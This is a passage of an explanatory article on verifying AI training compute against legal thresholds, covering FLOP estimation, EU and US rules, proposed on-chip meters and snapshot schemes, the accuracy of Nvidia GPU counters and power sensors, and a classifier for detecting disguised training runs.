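# On-Chip Usage Metering and Tamper-Evident Logging of AI Compute

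## What is compute metering, and what would it be for?

Compute metering means recording how much arithmetic an AI job performs, either on the chips that perform it or with instruments beside them, so that someone outside the company can check the amount later. Several laws impose extra duties on a developer once training a model has used more than a stated amount of computation, but regulators usually have to rely on the developer's own figure. Proposals for metering aim to address this weakness.

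An AI chip is a processor that carries out many multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, and Google's TPUs do similar work. Companies connect thousands of AI chips with fast links to form a cluster that can work on one job. The job that most concerns regulators is training, in which software feeds a model a huge amount of text or other data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference use the same chips and much the same arithmetic.

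The usual unit for that arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Compute is the total number of operations that a job performs, while FLOP/s is a rate, operations per second. Many documents write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate. A chip's peak rate is the highest rate on its maker's data sheet. Real jobs fall well short of it because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. A job's utilization is the share of the peak rate that it achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for training language models.

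### Two ways to estimate a training run

A developer who knows the design of a model can estimate its training compute on the back of an envelope. Language models handle text as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. For each token, the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

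training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and for those only the active parameters count.

The other estimate starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak rate per chip × utilization

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Counting by parameters gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company used 10,000 chips for 35 days, about 3.02 million seconds. Each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of Nvidia's H100, and the job ran at 40% utilization. Counting by hardware gives 10^4 × (3.02 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4, or 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP.

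If the company reports 30% utilization instead of 40%, the hardware figure drops to 0.91 × 10^25, and a run that was above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 appears to fall below it. For the same chips and the same five weeks, utilization between 20% and 60% gives figures from 0.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^25. An outsider can look for evidence of the number of chips and days in invoices and electricity bills, but evidence of utilization is much harder to find.

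The formulas work well when the inputs are honestly reported. For Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues find that the simple rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They also cite earlier work in which parameter and hardware estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They advise regulators to ask for both estimates and to treat a large disagreement as a sign of non-compliance.

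That check is weaker than it looks because the two estimates are not independent. Developers commonly calculate utilization by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations the model's design requires for each token, then dividing by the hardware's peak rate. The utilization figure therefore already depends on the parameter count and the token count. A developer who halves the token count in its report will also halve the utilization it reports, and the two estimates will still agree. The regulator needs a measure of the chips' activity that does not depend on the developer's records, and a meter would supply one.

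A meter would count hardware operations, meaning all the arithmetic the chips execute, including repeated and wasted work. This is often more than the number of model operations given by the parameter formula, which covers only the arithmetic that a model's size and training data require. For example, when a machine fails, the run goes back to its last saved state and repeats the work done since then.

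### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, regulators presume that a model is "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, they presume that it carries systemic risk, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold and keep records of how it estimated its compute. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers may use either of the two estimation methods, within an error margin of 30%. According to EUbusiness,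 the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York then adopted the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies the threshold to developers of "frontier" models and places the heaviest duties on the companies with the largest revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

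Lawmakers chose compute because it roughly tracks a model's abilities and because a developer can estimate it before training begins. It also tracks training cost. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with about $7 million. Critics object that better algorithms let smaller runs produce equally capable models, and that a developer can add ability after training by spending more compute on inference. If they are right, even a perfect meter would enforce a poorly chosen threshold, so the case for metering depends on first judging that the threshold is worth enforcing.

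None of these regimes has an independent technical check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they all rely on developers' self-reported figures. A developer could under-report the compute of a declared model or not declare the model at all. To catch under-reporting, Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat the two estimates as implausible when they differ by more than a factor of ten. The European and American thresholds themselves differ by a factor of ten, so such a coarse test would catch only gross falsehoods. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own figures cannot expose a determined fraud, and that direct verification would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

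### Who might be hiding what

How good a meter has to be depends on who might want to defeat it. The operator, called the "prover" in much of the literature, runs the monitored chips. The verifier is the outside party (a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body) that checks the operator's claims.

An honest developer audited by a regulator may still report the wrong figure, through an arithmetic mistake or a generous reading of what counts. But the regulator can demand documents and impose fines, and employees can report what they know. Ordinary logs may therefore be enough if they are complete and the regulator can redo the calculation. Erben and colleagues would even accept averages for a whole cluster, because at 100,000 GPUs some piece of hardware fails about every half hour and a separate log for each chip becomes unwieldy.

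A harder problem is a cloud customer who conceals a training run from the company that rents out the chips. The customer controls the software on the rented machines and can lie about its purpose, while the provider holds the building, the network and the chips. The meter has to withstand software tampering, but the customer has no physical access to it. A more important weakness is that a customer can split a run among several providers, each of which sees only its own part. If the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, the provider's confirmation adds little.

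A state that hides a training run from a treaty partner has almost every advantage. It controls the buildings and can open the chips, rewrite their firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and call on its intelligence services. It may also keep some chips undeclared. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out to design a system that would work even here, and made the task easier by assuming that the operator is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Against such an operator, a meter need only be tamper-evident, meaning that any alteration leaves a trace an inspector can find. Ansari recommends the same standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This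 approach depends heavily on the assumption about motive. A government that means to quit the treaty, or expects to finish its model before anyone can respond, has little reason to avoid leaving traces.

### Proposals since 2023

The design in Shavit's paper would work out total compute from a verified record of training rather than by counting operations. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights (its parameters at that point in training) from the chip's memory and log a short digital fingerprint of it. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer for the transcript that accounts for each fingerprint. Re-running parts of the transcript would show whether that training could have produced those weights.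 The verified transcript would also provide other facts that a rule might refer to, such as the kind of data used.

For this to work, the verifier must know where all the chips are, so the proposal includes supply-chain monitoring. Shavit acknowledged from the start that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that anyone who gathered enough of them could train outside the system. The number of unmonitored chips limits how small a training run inspectors can reliably detect.

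In January 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Wide coverage would therefore take five and a half to eight years from the start of work. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND also published a report that month. According to Ansari, it describes counters already on the H100, which are registers that tally or sample activity such as instructions, memory traffic and power, and suggests that designers could adapt them and add a maximum value set by a licence.

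In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEG. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit beside the AI chip inside an enclosure that detects intrusion, and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. It could add up operations, avoid counting the same work twice and issue signed records of the total. If someone forced the enclosure open, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys, and it could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but acknowledged that early ones "may need to compromise on security". According to Ansari, nobody has published a figure for how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

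A separate design by Petrie would instead spread the protection across about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works and can be renewed only by a new authorization. With fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would together take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks rather than one, but the blocks would be exposed across the surface of the chip, with no common enclosure around them.

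Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, sorts 20 such mechanisms into four grades of readiness. On-chip metering is in the third, "requires R&D", which covers technically plausible ideas with no working prototype. Only the speculative grade is lower. Inspections of data centres and analysis of cloud billing records count as deployable now. Ansari based the grades on a review of the literature, not on device tests, and chose the more cautious grade where sources disagreed. Even so, the low grade is awkward for treaty-makers, because metering is among the tools that an agreement between rival states would need most.

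Today's data-centre GPUs have no sealed usage log. Their counters help engineers find faults and tune programs, but software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari rates them the weakest metering option against a hostile operator. The H100's security hardware holds keys fixed at manufacture, checks the firmware's signature at startup, and can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the chip's identity and the state of its software. These features can help identify the chip and its firmware, but they do not keep a history of the arithmetic the chip has done.

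### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, but for a different purpose. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, aims to stop smuggling to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 calls for a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's premises would qualify, so the mechanism need not be electronic. The bill also permits attestations by companies and signals that a chip sends to show its location.

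Industry and sponsors disagree about how hard even this would be. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, which belongs to the association, did not put this in writing.

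The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose support they needed, gave his approval on 3 December. Negotiators had not yet released the final text. That same week, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies abroad would have to run its Fleet Intelligence program, which US government auditors could use to trace the chips.

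The Act covers where chips are but not what they compute, so a chip at the location its export licence specifies can still contribute to an undeclared training run. However, location records would give a verifier a count of the chips that should be reporting, which every metering scheme needs.

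## What should a chip record?

A threshold rule limits the amount of computation that goes into one model, and no single reading on a chip measures that amount. The easiest readings to take show only the most work a chip could have done. Readings that link the work to a particular model reveal far more about the developer's business.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose "secure meters" that would count arithmetic operations, instructions, memory transfers and data leaving the chip. The meters would also track use of the matrix units, the circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once and do nearly all the arithmetic in training. Other proposals would log each kernel (a small program that the chip runs) or a hash of the chip's memory contents (a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the data does).

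| Quantity | What it shows about the size of a run | What it misses | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered-on time | A ceiling: time multiplied by peak rate | Whether the chip did any work | When the machine was on |
| Clock cycles | A tighter ceiling, since chips often run below their top clock speed | Whether a cycle did any arithmetic | Roughly when the chip was active |
| Busy time | How long some program was running | How much arithmetic the program did | The operator's working pattern |
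| Matrix operations, by number format | Nearly all the hardware operations | Which model they went into, and how many were repeats | The pace of work and the choice of formats |
| Memory traffic | Little directly, but it helps to tell training from inference | Arithmetic on data already inside the processor | Hints of the model's size and the type of job |
| Bytes sent to other chips | Whether the chip was part of a larger job | The arithmetic itself | Hints of how the developer divides a model among chips |
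| List of programs run | Operations, worked out from the size of each calculation | Whether the chip ran the programs as listed | Much of the model's design |
| Hashes of memory snapshots | Nothing alone; with a full training record, the whole run up to that moment | Anything the chip did between snapshots | Nothing alone, but checking them requires the weights and data |

Time is easy to record and can settle more cases than one might expect. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s trained a model for 35 days. Based on powered-on time, the run could have used at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so it may or may not have passed the European threshold of 10^25. But a company with only 1,000 of those chips could have used at most 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the same period, so a regulator could confirm that it stayed below the threshold without more detailed measurements. Recording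 busy time adds less information than its name suggests, because a chip can count as busy while its program is waiting for memory.

The count of matrix operations comes closest to what the law limits. Its main weakness is that it does not show which model the operations were for. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a developer that owns its data centre and reports 80% of its compute as inference and 20% as training, when all of it is being used for one training run. An operation count would be consistent with either account. The developer could also report one long run as several unrelated short ones.

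Memory and network readings help a little with this. Ansari cites classifiers that used these readings, along with power use and processor core activity, to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But that was in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise their work.

### Why the number format matters

Chips can store each number in more or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise but the arithmetic faster. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The later H100's peak rate also roughly doubles between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, from about 1,000 trillion to 1,980 trillion.

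Suppose a meter shows that 10,000 A100s kept their matrix units fully occupied for a total of 25 days. The chips did 6.7 × 10^24 operations if the work was in 16-bit numbers, which is below the European threshold, or 1.35 × 10^25 if it was in 8-bit numbers, which is above it. A single run can also mix formats, as DeepSeek-V3's training did, so one format label for the whole job would not be enough.

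A count of operations, like a record of time, is ambiguous if the number format is unknown. A total of 10^25 operations takes half as many chip-hours in 8-bit form as in 16-bit form, so a verifier needs the format to compare the total with the machines' capacity. The format can also determine whether operations count toward a legal threshold. The EU's threshold refers to floating-point operations, so a meter that followed its wording exactly would record none of the A100's 8-bit operations, which use integers. California's threshold covers both integer and floating-point operations.

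American export controls adjust for number format by multiplying a chip's rate by the number of bits, which gives the A100 a score of 4,992 at both 16 bits (312 × 16) and 8 bits (624 × 8). A threshold on training could use a similar weighting. The safest design is for the meter to keep a separate total for each format, so that lawmakers can choose or change the weighting without requiring changes to the chips.

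### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit's design, outlined earlier, approaches the problem from the other end, by recording traces of the model itself. In detail, it works as follows:

1. At random moments, firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to storage that the operator controls. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each copy holds only a part of the model. An operator who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand, which is why the moments have to be random.
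2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy. It keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The developer's transcript of the run has to include the random seed, the exact order of the training data and full copies of the model at regular intervals.
4. Besides reading the hashes on the sampled chips, an inspector checks serial numbers and looks for physical tampering. For each hash, the developer must supply the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them.
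5. On an isolated cluster that both sides trust, the verifier retrains a few short stretches of the run and checks that each one ends close to the next saved copy of the model.
6. If the transcript passes, the verifier calculates the compute from it.

Snapshots of a model's weights are stronger evidence than a counter reading because they are much harder to fake consistently. A falsely lowered count looks like any other number, but a developer who lies about how a model was trained has to invent another training history that leads to the same weights. The snapshots also make it harder to pass off a long run as several short ones. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, so a "new" run that began where the last one stopped would fail the check.

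The verifier has to find only one incriminating chip. Take an operator with 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, and suppose that a run goes over the limit by as much again. The excess alone would occupy at least 314 chips for a year, or 0.314% of the stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month. Shavit finds that 771 inspections a year would then be enough for a 90% chance of catching the run:

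1 − (1 − 0.00314 × 0.95)^771 ≈ 0.9

The calculation assumes the chips run at their peak rate. At realistic speeds the operator would need more chips, which would improve the inspectors' odds. For a limit of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, near the size of GPT-3's training run in 2020, the number of inspections needed rises to about 24,300 a year, so the method suits only the largest runs.

Checking a training run takes time, storage and trusted hardware. While one chip takes a snapshot, the others working on the same job may have to wait. Each full copy of a large model can take up terabytes, and the developer has to keep a series of them until the inspectors come. The verifier needs a trusted cluster, and even that cannot reproduce a run exactly, because small hardware differences make repeated runs diverge. Some methods force an exact repeat, but *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training,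 notes that they can raise costs or change how the training runs.

The verifier therefore has to accept an approximate match, which leaves room for forgery. Researchers have already forged records that passed Proof-of-Learning, the original version of the retraining check. Shavit left a secure version as an open problem, along with two practical problems. The firmware has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. It also has no simple way to distinguish training from other workloads, such as climate modelling, and until someone solves that, some chips would have to be exempt.

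More recent work has reduced the overhead of keeping the record. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that hashes a compressed summary of the weights at every update and replays a random sample of the updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, it lengthened training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. The software runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter the disguised program that signs the record. It would suit a company that wants to prove what went into a declared model, but it would not reveal an undeclared one. Shavit's firmware, by contrast, would take snapshots of every run on the monitored chips.

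### Where the meter could sit

A meter in the chip's circuits can give the most direct count, because it can count operations as the matrix units perform them. To tamper with it, an attacker would have to interfere with signals inside the silicon. Users can reset today's performance counters, so O'Gara and colleagues want meters whose totals only go up and survive a loss of power. Saving the total to permanent memory after every operation would be too slow and would wear the memory out, so they suggest saving it about once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last save if the supply fails.

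The verifier would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which would be hard for China if the chips are American. No one can add circuits to a chip that has already been sold, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest in frontier development, a range that overlaps the CNAS estimate. Correcting a mistake in the circuits would also require replacing the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

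A firmware update could add a meter to chips already in use. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, and at least one of them can access all of the chip's memory. The manufacturer would have to write or approve the update, because the chip accepts only firmware with the right signature. Someone with physical access may be able to defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment it happens. Firmware is therefore a reasonable place to meter cloud customers, who never touch the machines, but not a government that owns them.

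A small processor in the memory stacks next to the AI chip could read the weights directly, which is ideal for snapshots. It would not observe the arithmetic, but it could recalculate a sample of the results. Samsung and other memory makers are trying to add processors of this kind, so the option depends on future products. The leading AI chips all use this type of memory, so one design might serve several chipmakers.

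Usage could be recorded in the network card, which operators can replace without touching the AI chip. Amazon already installs its own. The card handles data passing between a server and the wider network, and in principle it can read the AI chip's memory. But chips in the same server or rack often exchange data over separate links that bypass the card. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocked other companies' devices from accessing the chip's memory.

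The FlexHEG design uses **a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure**. According to its 2024 founding memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the processor would read the AI chip's counters, the instructions being sent to that chip, a protected clock and messages from other such processors. Both sides could inspect a small processor with a published design more easily than a whole AI chip. Baker and colleagues favour the separation because designers of a chip that both runs and checks the work must trade speed against security.

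A sealed processor that relied on the chip's own counters would sign any false readings they produced. Petrie and Aarne suggest guarding against this by having the processor recalculate a random portion of the chip's results. The processor would need about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip to keep up with just one of that chip's 192 processing blocks.

Some versions could go onto existing servers, but the enclosure would have to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and technicians could not open it freely for repairs. Ansari suggests using the existing counters first, for domestic rules and cooperative companies, and sealed processors later, where rival states need more assurance. That order makes sense as long as nobody treats the early counters as adequate for a treaty.

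### The smallest useful record

For a rule with a single compute threshold, each chip could record its identity, the start and end of each recording period, and a running total of matrix operations in each number format. If the totals for all of an operator's chips add up to less than the threshold, no run on those chips can have crossed it. If they add up to more, the operator has to divide the total among the jobs it declares, and the verifier has to check that division against other evidence. The record would show how much computation the chips did but almost nothing about the models.

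A rule that required proof of how much compute went into each model would need a way to follow results from chip to chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes signed "receipts" that would travel with the data and record the number of operations used to produce it. Snapshot hashes and transcripts would be needed to enforce limits on training data or methods, or a treaty that required a state to show it had trained nothing undeclared. A list of the programs run could help an operator account for non-AI work, such as climate modelling, but for AI jobs it would expose much of the model's design.

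## How far can the counters in today's GPUs be trusted?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have counters that track the matrix units, so in principle an auditor could get most of the smallest useful record from chips in use today. Nvidia's own engineers have found these counters fairly accurate on large jobs. The weak point is the software the readings pass through, which the machine's owner controls.

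### Three layers of measurement

The simplest readings come from the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), which engineers usually query with the nvidia-smi command. NVML reports power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, traffic to and from the host computer, and a percentage called "GPU utilization". Reading these values does not measurably slow the job.

Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reports averages from hardware counters inside the chip, including matrix-unit activity and traffic on the fast links between GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Profiling*, DCGM reports once a second by default and ten times a second at most, slows the job very little, and needs administrator rights. On some older chips, it cannot read every counter at once. On the V100, for example, it has to switch between measuring processor activity and matrix activity, and estimate each from samples.

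Programmers who want to know why a particular kernel is slow use a third tool, Nsight Compute. The chip can collect only a limited number of counters at a time, so the tool may have to run the same kernel repeatedly. According to Nvidia's *Profiling Guide*, Nsight Compute saves the memory the kernel can access and, before each repeat, restores whatever the kernel changed.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposed using Nsight Compute's counters to check which kind of model a GPU is running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) put the overhead of that method at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. This is too slow for metering a whole training run, although an inspector might profile a few seconds of one.

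AMD's chips have similar management readings, called ROCm SMI. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, which documents a tool that collects data from both makers' chips, shows that both sets of readings come from the driver on each machine. An auditor would therefore have much the same trouble trusting either maker's readings.

### What "100% utilization" means

Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilization as the percentage of time during which one or more kernels were running, measured over a period of between a sixth of a second and one second. An H100 has 132 processors, but a program that kept only one of them busy would produce a reading of 100%. So would a program that spent most of its time waiting. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* warns that the figure can stay high while chips are merely synchronizing with one another.

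DCGM's "SM activity" is more informative because it averages over all the processors, so one busy processor out of 132 would give a reading below 1%. But it still counts processors as active while they wait for data from memory. Nvidia says a value of 80% or more is necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use of the chip.

The most important metric for metering is "Tensor Activity", the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units (which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores) were active. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the processors worked the whole time or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. The difference matters for tuning a program but not for metering, because the amount of arithmetic is the same. On newer GPUs, DCGM also has separate counters for matrix work in different number formats, which is close to what a compute threshold would need.

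Even specialists can misread these definitions. When Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) tested a newer group of NVML metrics in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, they found that processor utilization could exceed GPU utilization, which they had assumed was impossible.

### From activity to operations

Tensor Activity is a share of clock cycles, and the length of a cycle changes as the chip speeds up or slows down to control its heat and power. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, correct for this:

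utilization ≈ Tensor Activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The result can go directly into the hardware formula for training compute. An H100 that averages 50% utilization for a day on 16-bit numbers performs 0.5 × (989 × 10^12) × 86,400, or about 4.3 × 10^19 operations. With 8-bit numbers, the same readings would correspond to about 8.5 × 10^19 operations.

The clock correction can be large. In a demonstration from Nvidia's documentation, an A100 multiplies 16-bit matrices at about 253 trillion operations per second, or 81% of its peak, while Tensor Activity reads 93%. A clock running below its maximum would explain the gap. The choice of maximum clock speed also matters. The H100's matrix units reach 1,830 MHz in the usual training formats, while the rest of the processor reaches 1,980 MHz. An auditor who divided by the higher figure would understate utilization by nearly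 8%.

DCGM averages Tensor Activity over time but reports the clock speed only at the moment of reading. On an H100 running a steady workload, Pedersen and colleagues saw the clock vary between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. This mattered little over longer periods. In a 50-minute test on the newer GB200, sampling every 30 seconds gave an average within 0.22 percentage points of the average from sampling every second.

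To test the formula, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. The counters usually overstated utilization by one to two percentage points, because the chip pads matrices to fit blocks of a fixed size and multiplies the padding too. After a correction for padding, at least 95% of the results in every combination were within two points of the true figure. The correction required a pass with Nsight Compute, so it would not be available in routine monitoring. But a meter of hardware operations may not need it, since the chip does perform the operations on the padding.

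Results from real training jobs were more mixed. For 608 jobs that each used between 8 and 5,888 H100s, Pedersen and colleagues compared the counters with the utilization that training software had calculated from the model's design. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the figures for individual jobs differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and the correlation was only 0.53.

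Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported a utilization of 54%, while the counters showed 26%. The software's formula used matrix sizes that were too large for part of the model. Correcting it lowered the reported figure to 18%, which was closer to the counters' figure but well below it. When Pedersen and colleagues left out 82 jobs affected by this mistake and another, the correlation rose to 0.78, but the two figures still differed by more than ten points for about one job in six.

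This is good evidence for metering, because an independent reading exposed errors that the developers had missed in their own figures. Agreement was also better on the largest jobs, which matter most to regulators. In groups using 768 or more GPUs, the average difference was between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points, or roughly 2% to 12% of the reported utilization. The EU's guidelines allow an error of 30%. But all the authors work for Nvidia, and the 608 jobs came from a single research group using the same training software, so an outside replication would be useful.

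### The power sensor

Arithmetic uses electricity, so power readings could help check the other counters. The sensor on the GPU's circuit board is less thorough than its steady stream of readings suggests. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with a program that switched rapidly between heavy work and idling. For the cards in their own laboratory, they also measured the current with an external meter.

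In tests, the power sensor on the A100 and H100 produced a new value every 100 milliseconds but averaged power over only 25 of them, so it missed what the chip did during the other 75. The H100 can also report an average over a full second, and does so by default. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with a general-purpose processor, the sensor missed 80% of the GPU's activity.

Nvidia's documentation gave the power sensor's accuracy as within 5 watts. Yang and colleagues found that the error was instead proportional to power, usually within about 5%, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700. Each card's error was consistent, so an auditor could correct it after checking that card once against an external meter. Comparing uncorrected readings from different cards would be unreliable.

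For short jobs, gaps in sampling can cause more error than poor calibration. Yang and colleagues measured the energy used by nine ordinary programs, including image recognition and language processing. Running each program once and using the uncorrected readings gave an average error of 39%. Repeating the program, staggering the repeats and discarding the first readings cut the error to 5%. A training run lasts weeks, so much of the sampling error should average out, but the calibration error will remain.

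NVML also has a cumulative energy counter, which researchers have recently preferred for short measurements. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) subtracts one reading of this counter from another, because power averaged over a second blurs short bursts of work. Researchers have studied AMD's sensors less. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes itself as among the first studies to compare on-chip and off-chip sensors in AMD's MI250X and MI300 systems.

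### Recognizing training from nine readings

A count of operations cannot distinguish training from inference. The classifiers that Ansari cites had been tested only on cooperative operators, but Rahman and Tajdari built a new classifier and tested it on disguised training.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine NVML readings, taken once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. None of these exposes the developer's code, data or weights. They collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

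Rahman and Tajdari divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or something else. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not learned from. They also left each GPU model in turn out of the data the classifier learned from and tested it on that model. Accuracy was above 99% for every model.

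The remaining errors could still be a nuisance in a large data centre. The classifier missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. If only 1% of a cloud provider's windows were training, then out of 10,000 windows the classifier would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 300. The provider would need to look at many windows from the same job before accusing a customer.

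Rahman and Tajdari then played both sides for five rounds, designing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognize them. A classifier that had never seen disguised training did badly against some of the disguises, and one escaped it completely. After retraining, the results depended on how familiar the disguise was:

| Kind of disguise | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Kinds included in the classifier's training | 100% |
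| Unfamiliar kinds, spread over several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% |
| Unfamiliar kinds, designed without seeing inside the classifier | 95% on average; 59% for the hardest |
| Unfamiliar kinds, designed with full knowledge of the classifier | 43% and 87% |

The last row describes an operator who has obtained the classifier and studied it. The best of these disguises escaped an earlier version of the classifier 94% of the time. The figures of 43% and 87% come from a version trained on other attacks of the same type, so they apply only if the verifier has already seen something similar. A verifier would have to keep the classifier secret and keep updating it.

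Rahman and Tajdari argue that the verifier has the advantage because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and the extra work uses energy. An operator can spread that work out or mix it with other work, but doing so slows the training. They conclude that hiding a training run would be uneconomic at the scale of the largest models.

That is plausible, but they did not test it near that scale. Their largest machines had eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They tested only Nvidia chips and only disguises written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning framework. They also had no examples of inference for many users at once, which is the everyday work of a commercial AI service, so the rate of false alarms there is unknown. The classifier only labels work as training, so a verifier would still need the matrix counters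 to measure how much training took place.

### Why the readings need protection

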